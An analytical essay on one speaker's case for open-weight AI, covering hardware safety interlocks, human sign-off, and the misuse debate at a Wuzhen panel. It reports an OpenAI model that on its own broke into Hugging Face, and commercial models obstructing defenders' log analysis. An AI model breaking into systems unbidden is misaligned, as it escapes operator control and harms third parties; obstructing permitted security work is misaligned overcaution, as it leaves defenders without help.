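In the first speech, Jiang described a one-person workshop that uses a computer-controlled machine tool. According to 财讯网, he thinks AI can handle the design, programming, fault-finding and scheduling. But he would have a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that follows fixed rules, handle emergency stops, limit switches (which halt a part that travels too far) and safety interlocks (which can, for example, keep a machine off while its door is open). He said that stopping at once when something goes wrong can't be left to a "probabilistic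 system."

This is sensible engineering because a language model may respond differently to the same situation twice, while a working controller cuts the power every time someone presses the button. The separation fails if the AI can change the controller's program. Jiang also praises the workshop's owner for being able to write a controller one day and redo a circuit board another. If AI helps write the controller, someone has to check the safety code independently.

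For other work, Jiang relies on a named person. In the small teams he recommends, one member sets the standard for the work and signs for the result, while another divides up the tasks and sets limits for the AI agents. He told executives to write a "responsibility card" for each project, stating what to do after an error, who reviews the work, who signs for it and how to reverse it. Two other cards cover the process and examples of correct work. He says a project shouldn't start unless executives can explain it clearly on all three.

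His best example is Linus Torvalds, who used Claude Code in October to write eight patches for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Four hours after Torvalds submitted them, a reviewer found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a certain order. The AI had written its own test, which missed the fault. Jiang concluded that even Torvalds can't do without strict checking.

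An employee's signature on an agent's work means little if the employee has no time to check it. The account cites a study by Anthropic in which agents worked six hours for every hour that staff worked. At that rate, an employee who did nothing but review would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Jiang recognizes that people have become the bottleneck, but he treats this mainly as a limit on output. A firm that follows his advice to run more agents in parallel will also need more reviewers, or its checks will become less thorough.

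### Errors, misuse and loss of control

Worries about AI safety fall into at least three groups. Reliability problems occur when a system makes mistakes while trying to do what its users want. In misuse, the system does what a user asks, but the user wants to cause harm. Loss of control means the system acts against its operators' wishes, and perhaps resists being stopped.

Jiang's remarks are almost entirely about reliability. His measures help a little with loss of control, because an independent emergency stop halts a machine whatever the reason for its behaviour. It wouldn't halt a software agent running on someone else's computer, though, and Jiang doesn't discuss AI that works against its operators. His measures do nothing about misuse, because they leave the stop button and the signature to the operator, who in that case is the person misusing the system.

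The same measures work equally well for open and closed models. The faulty Linux patch came from a tool that runs on closed models. Jiang's safety advice therefore has no bearing on whether companies should publish their models' weights.

### The case against publishing dangerous models

The misuse objection to open weights has three premises:

- Nobody can undo a release, because the developer has no way to recall the copies that people have downloaded.
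- Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
- A sufficiently capable model can help someone do serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or developing weapons.

If all three are true, a developer who publishes such a model gives dangerous people a tool that no one can take away. The owner of a closed model can also make mistakes, but can filter requests, suspend accounts and repair the model for everyone at once. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, a forum post written after DeepSeek released R1, describes the usual approach to safety as combining alignment (training a model to act on human values) with control over who can use it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, and users can then undo the alignment.

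The first premise is hard to dispute, especially since developers keep making new models from old ones. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 10,000 ModelScope users. About 96% were willing to publish what they built from the community's resources, though about half of all respondents attached conditions or wanted incentives. If a company deleted its own copy of a model, the published models built from it would remain online.

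Chinese institutions are also concerned about serious harm from AI. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report on the misuse of advanced AI by terrorist groups and international criminal gangs. The report followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, China's most influential AI standards body had already covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, along with the worldwide spread of open models.

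Such documents show that experts are worried, but not that any particular open model is dangerous enough to withhold. Critics would also have to show that the new model adds substantially to what a criminal could already do with older open models, closed models and ordinary research, and that this added harm outweighs the benefits of publishing, including the benefits to people defending against attacks. Supporters and critics of open models disagree mostly about these two points.

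### The replies at Wuzhen

On a panel at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026, the moderator, Wang Jian, who heads the research institute Zhejiang Lab, asked what happens to privacy and safety once many more people have a model. Three Chinese developers answered. Jiang was not on the panel, and nothing suggests that he agrees with their answers.

Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models, granted the first two premises, even though Alibaba publishes many open models. According to *China Youth Daily*'s *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026), he said that a developer can't take back an open model or repair it online, as the owner of a closed one can. He added that an open model's safety depends heavily on its training because it has no outer layer of protection, and that others can get round its safeguards once they have the weights.

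Liu then argued that openness also improves safety, because more researchers can examine a published model. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, went further in a memo described in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, writing that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. Outside scrutiny helps with reliability but does less about misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded a flawed model has no reason to install the corrected version. Access also doesn't guarantee that many people will examine the model. In ModelScope's survey, 47% of respondents built productivity tools and only 7% built applications for safety governance.

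Liu's argument about defence is stronger. He expects open models to get better at protecting computer networks as their abilities grow, and an incident supports him. In July 2026, an OpenAI model, acting on its own, broke into Hugging Face. Yuyuan Tantian's *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the site's security team had at least ten thousand log entries to analyse. Commercial models kept obstructing the work, so the team ran Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished within hours.

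This was a real benefit of open weights. But if the commercial models refused because the logs contained material from an attack, a model without such refusals would be just as useful to attackers. Which side gains more probably depends on the field. A defender who finds a software flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it, but a weapon may have no comparable fix. The incident is also an example of loss of control, so it provides little evidence about how often criminals succeed with open models.

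Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, replied that closed models are risky too, since people can misuse any model and AI brings dangers of its own. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his point. Closed models are also risky because outsiders can't examine them properly. In *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* (2025), Zheng and Li give the example of GPT-4, whose biases and security flaws were hard to assess because OpenAI kept its design and training data secret. But even if closed models are unsafe, the misuse objection still holds if publishing a dangerous model makes matters worse, and an owner who discovers the danger late can still withdraw a closed model.

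Gao's other answer, which could matter more, was that many companies now analyse their models and limit the abilities of those they publish. In *Zhejiang Online*'s account of the panel (2026), he said DeepSeek is exploring both methods and will keep sharing its results. If a developer could remove a dangerous ability so thoroughly that further training didn't restore it, removing the safeguards would no longer be enough to make the model dangerous. Neither account of the panel includes evidence that DeepSeek can do this yet.

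Liu also discussed a proposal to sort models into three grades, with free access to weak models, conditions on those in the middle and restrictions on the strongest. He objected that developers may be underestimating today's models, because better training methods could bring out hidden abilities in a few years. This is a good criticism of the grades, but it also makes open release look riskier. If a model may become more dangerous after everyone has a copy, its developer should leave a wider margin of safety before publishing it.

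He would rather look for solutions in laws and industry rules than in the model itself. Laws can deter criminals whom the police can find, though copies of a model also reach countries where enforcement is weak. Laws can also require developers to test a model before release, but officials would then have to decide which results are too dangerous, which is a form of grading. Chinese policy already leans toward grading. Framework 2.0 includes a scheme for grading risks, and a policy specialist told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could open basic abilities, release some advanced ones in limited form and control access to high-risk ones. The Next Web reports that Beijing is considering curbs on the country's best open models.

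The other two speakers were more concerned with honest users. Feng Wen, chief architect at the AI company MiniMax, said that businesses adapting an open model think together about how to use it safely in their industry. John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance, has a friend, the chair of a bank, who worries about using open models of unknown origin. Jiang's advice to make a named person sign for the result would help this friend somewhat, because it would settle who is responsible inside the bank. It would not settle who is responsible for a hidden fault in the model the bank downloaded.

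### How to read his silence

None of Jiang's known statements since 2023 were on a subject that called for discussing misuse. Even in Changsha, he was speaking to developers and executives about business opportunities, and the account of those speeches may have left out remarks on risks.

His absence from the report on the May 2025 GOSIM forum in Paris means even less. The forum included a panel on responsible practices, and Osborne lists trust, safety and reliability among the main obstacles to companies' use of open models. But the participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard without revealing who said it, so the report could not have named Jiang even if he had spoken there about misuse.

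In July 2025, researchers surveyed 1,136 people in China's open-source AI community for *Open-Source AI*, with support from the OpenAtom Foundation, on whose council Jiang later sat. The most common reason for choosing a closed model was better control of 安全 risks, which 43% selected, while 32% gave the same reason for choosing an open one. Unknown 安全 risks were also the most common obstacle to open models, at 37%. Respondents raised these concerns even though the researchers recruited them largely through ModelScope, where one would expect people to favour open models. 安全 means both safety and security, so they may have been thinking of wrong answers, data leaks or criminals.

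Kimi K3, the model Jiang used as an example in Changsha, had also prompted discussion of safety. Two months earlier, Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) had introduced a podcast on open models and "the next frontier of AI safety". Chinese experts and developers were discussing the dangers publicly, so it is unlikely that Jiang avoided the subject because it was forbidden.

Jiang's public case for openness does not address misuse, so anyone who relies on it has to find an answer to that objection elsewhere. His silence does not show that he thinks misuse is unimportant, or that he would answer as Liu did.

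### A limit on the most capable models

If developers accepted the objection only for the most capable models and kept publishing the rest, most of Jiang's arguments would still hold. His advice to keep records in plain text doesn't depend on open models. His argument that free code saves effort would still apply to programming tools such as AtomCode, and companies could still adapt smaller models to their own trades. A firm's private judgment would remain valuable even if the firm had to rent its model.

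A strict limit on open models would weaken Jiang's example of Harvey. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world when Moonshot released it, so such a limit might well have kept it closed. Harvey would then have had to build on a weaker model or depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Jiang's 2019 story about volunteers improving a Go program would also be somewhat less persuasive, because volunteers couldn't work directly on the best models.

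The effect would depend on whether the limit was fixed or moved over time. A fixed limit would bar the open release of any model above a certain level of danger. Open developers, who trail closed ones by some months, would eventually reach it and have to stop, while closed models continued to improve. A moving limit might let developers publish each model a year after it first appeared. That would preserve nearly all of Jiang's case and give defenders a year to prepare, but the model itself would be no less dangerous when published.
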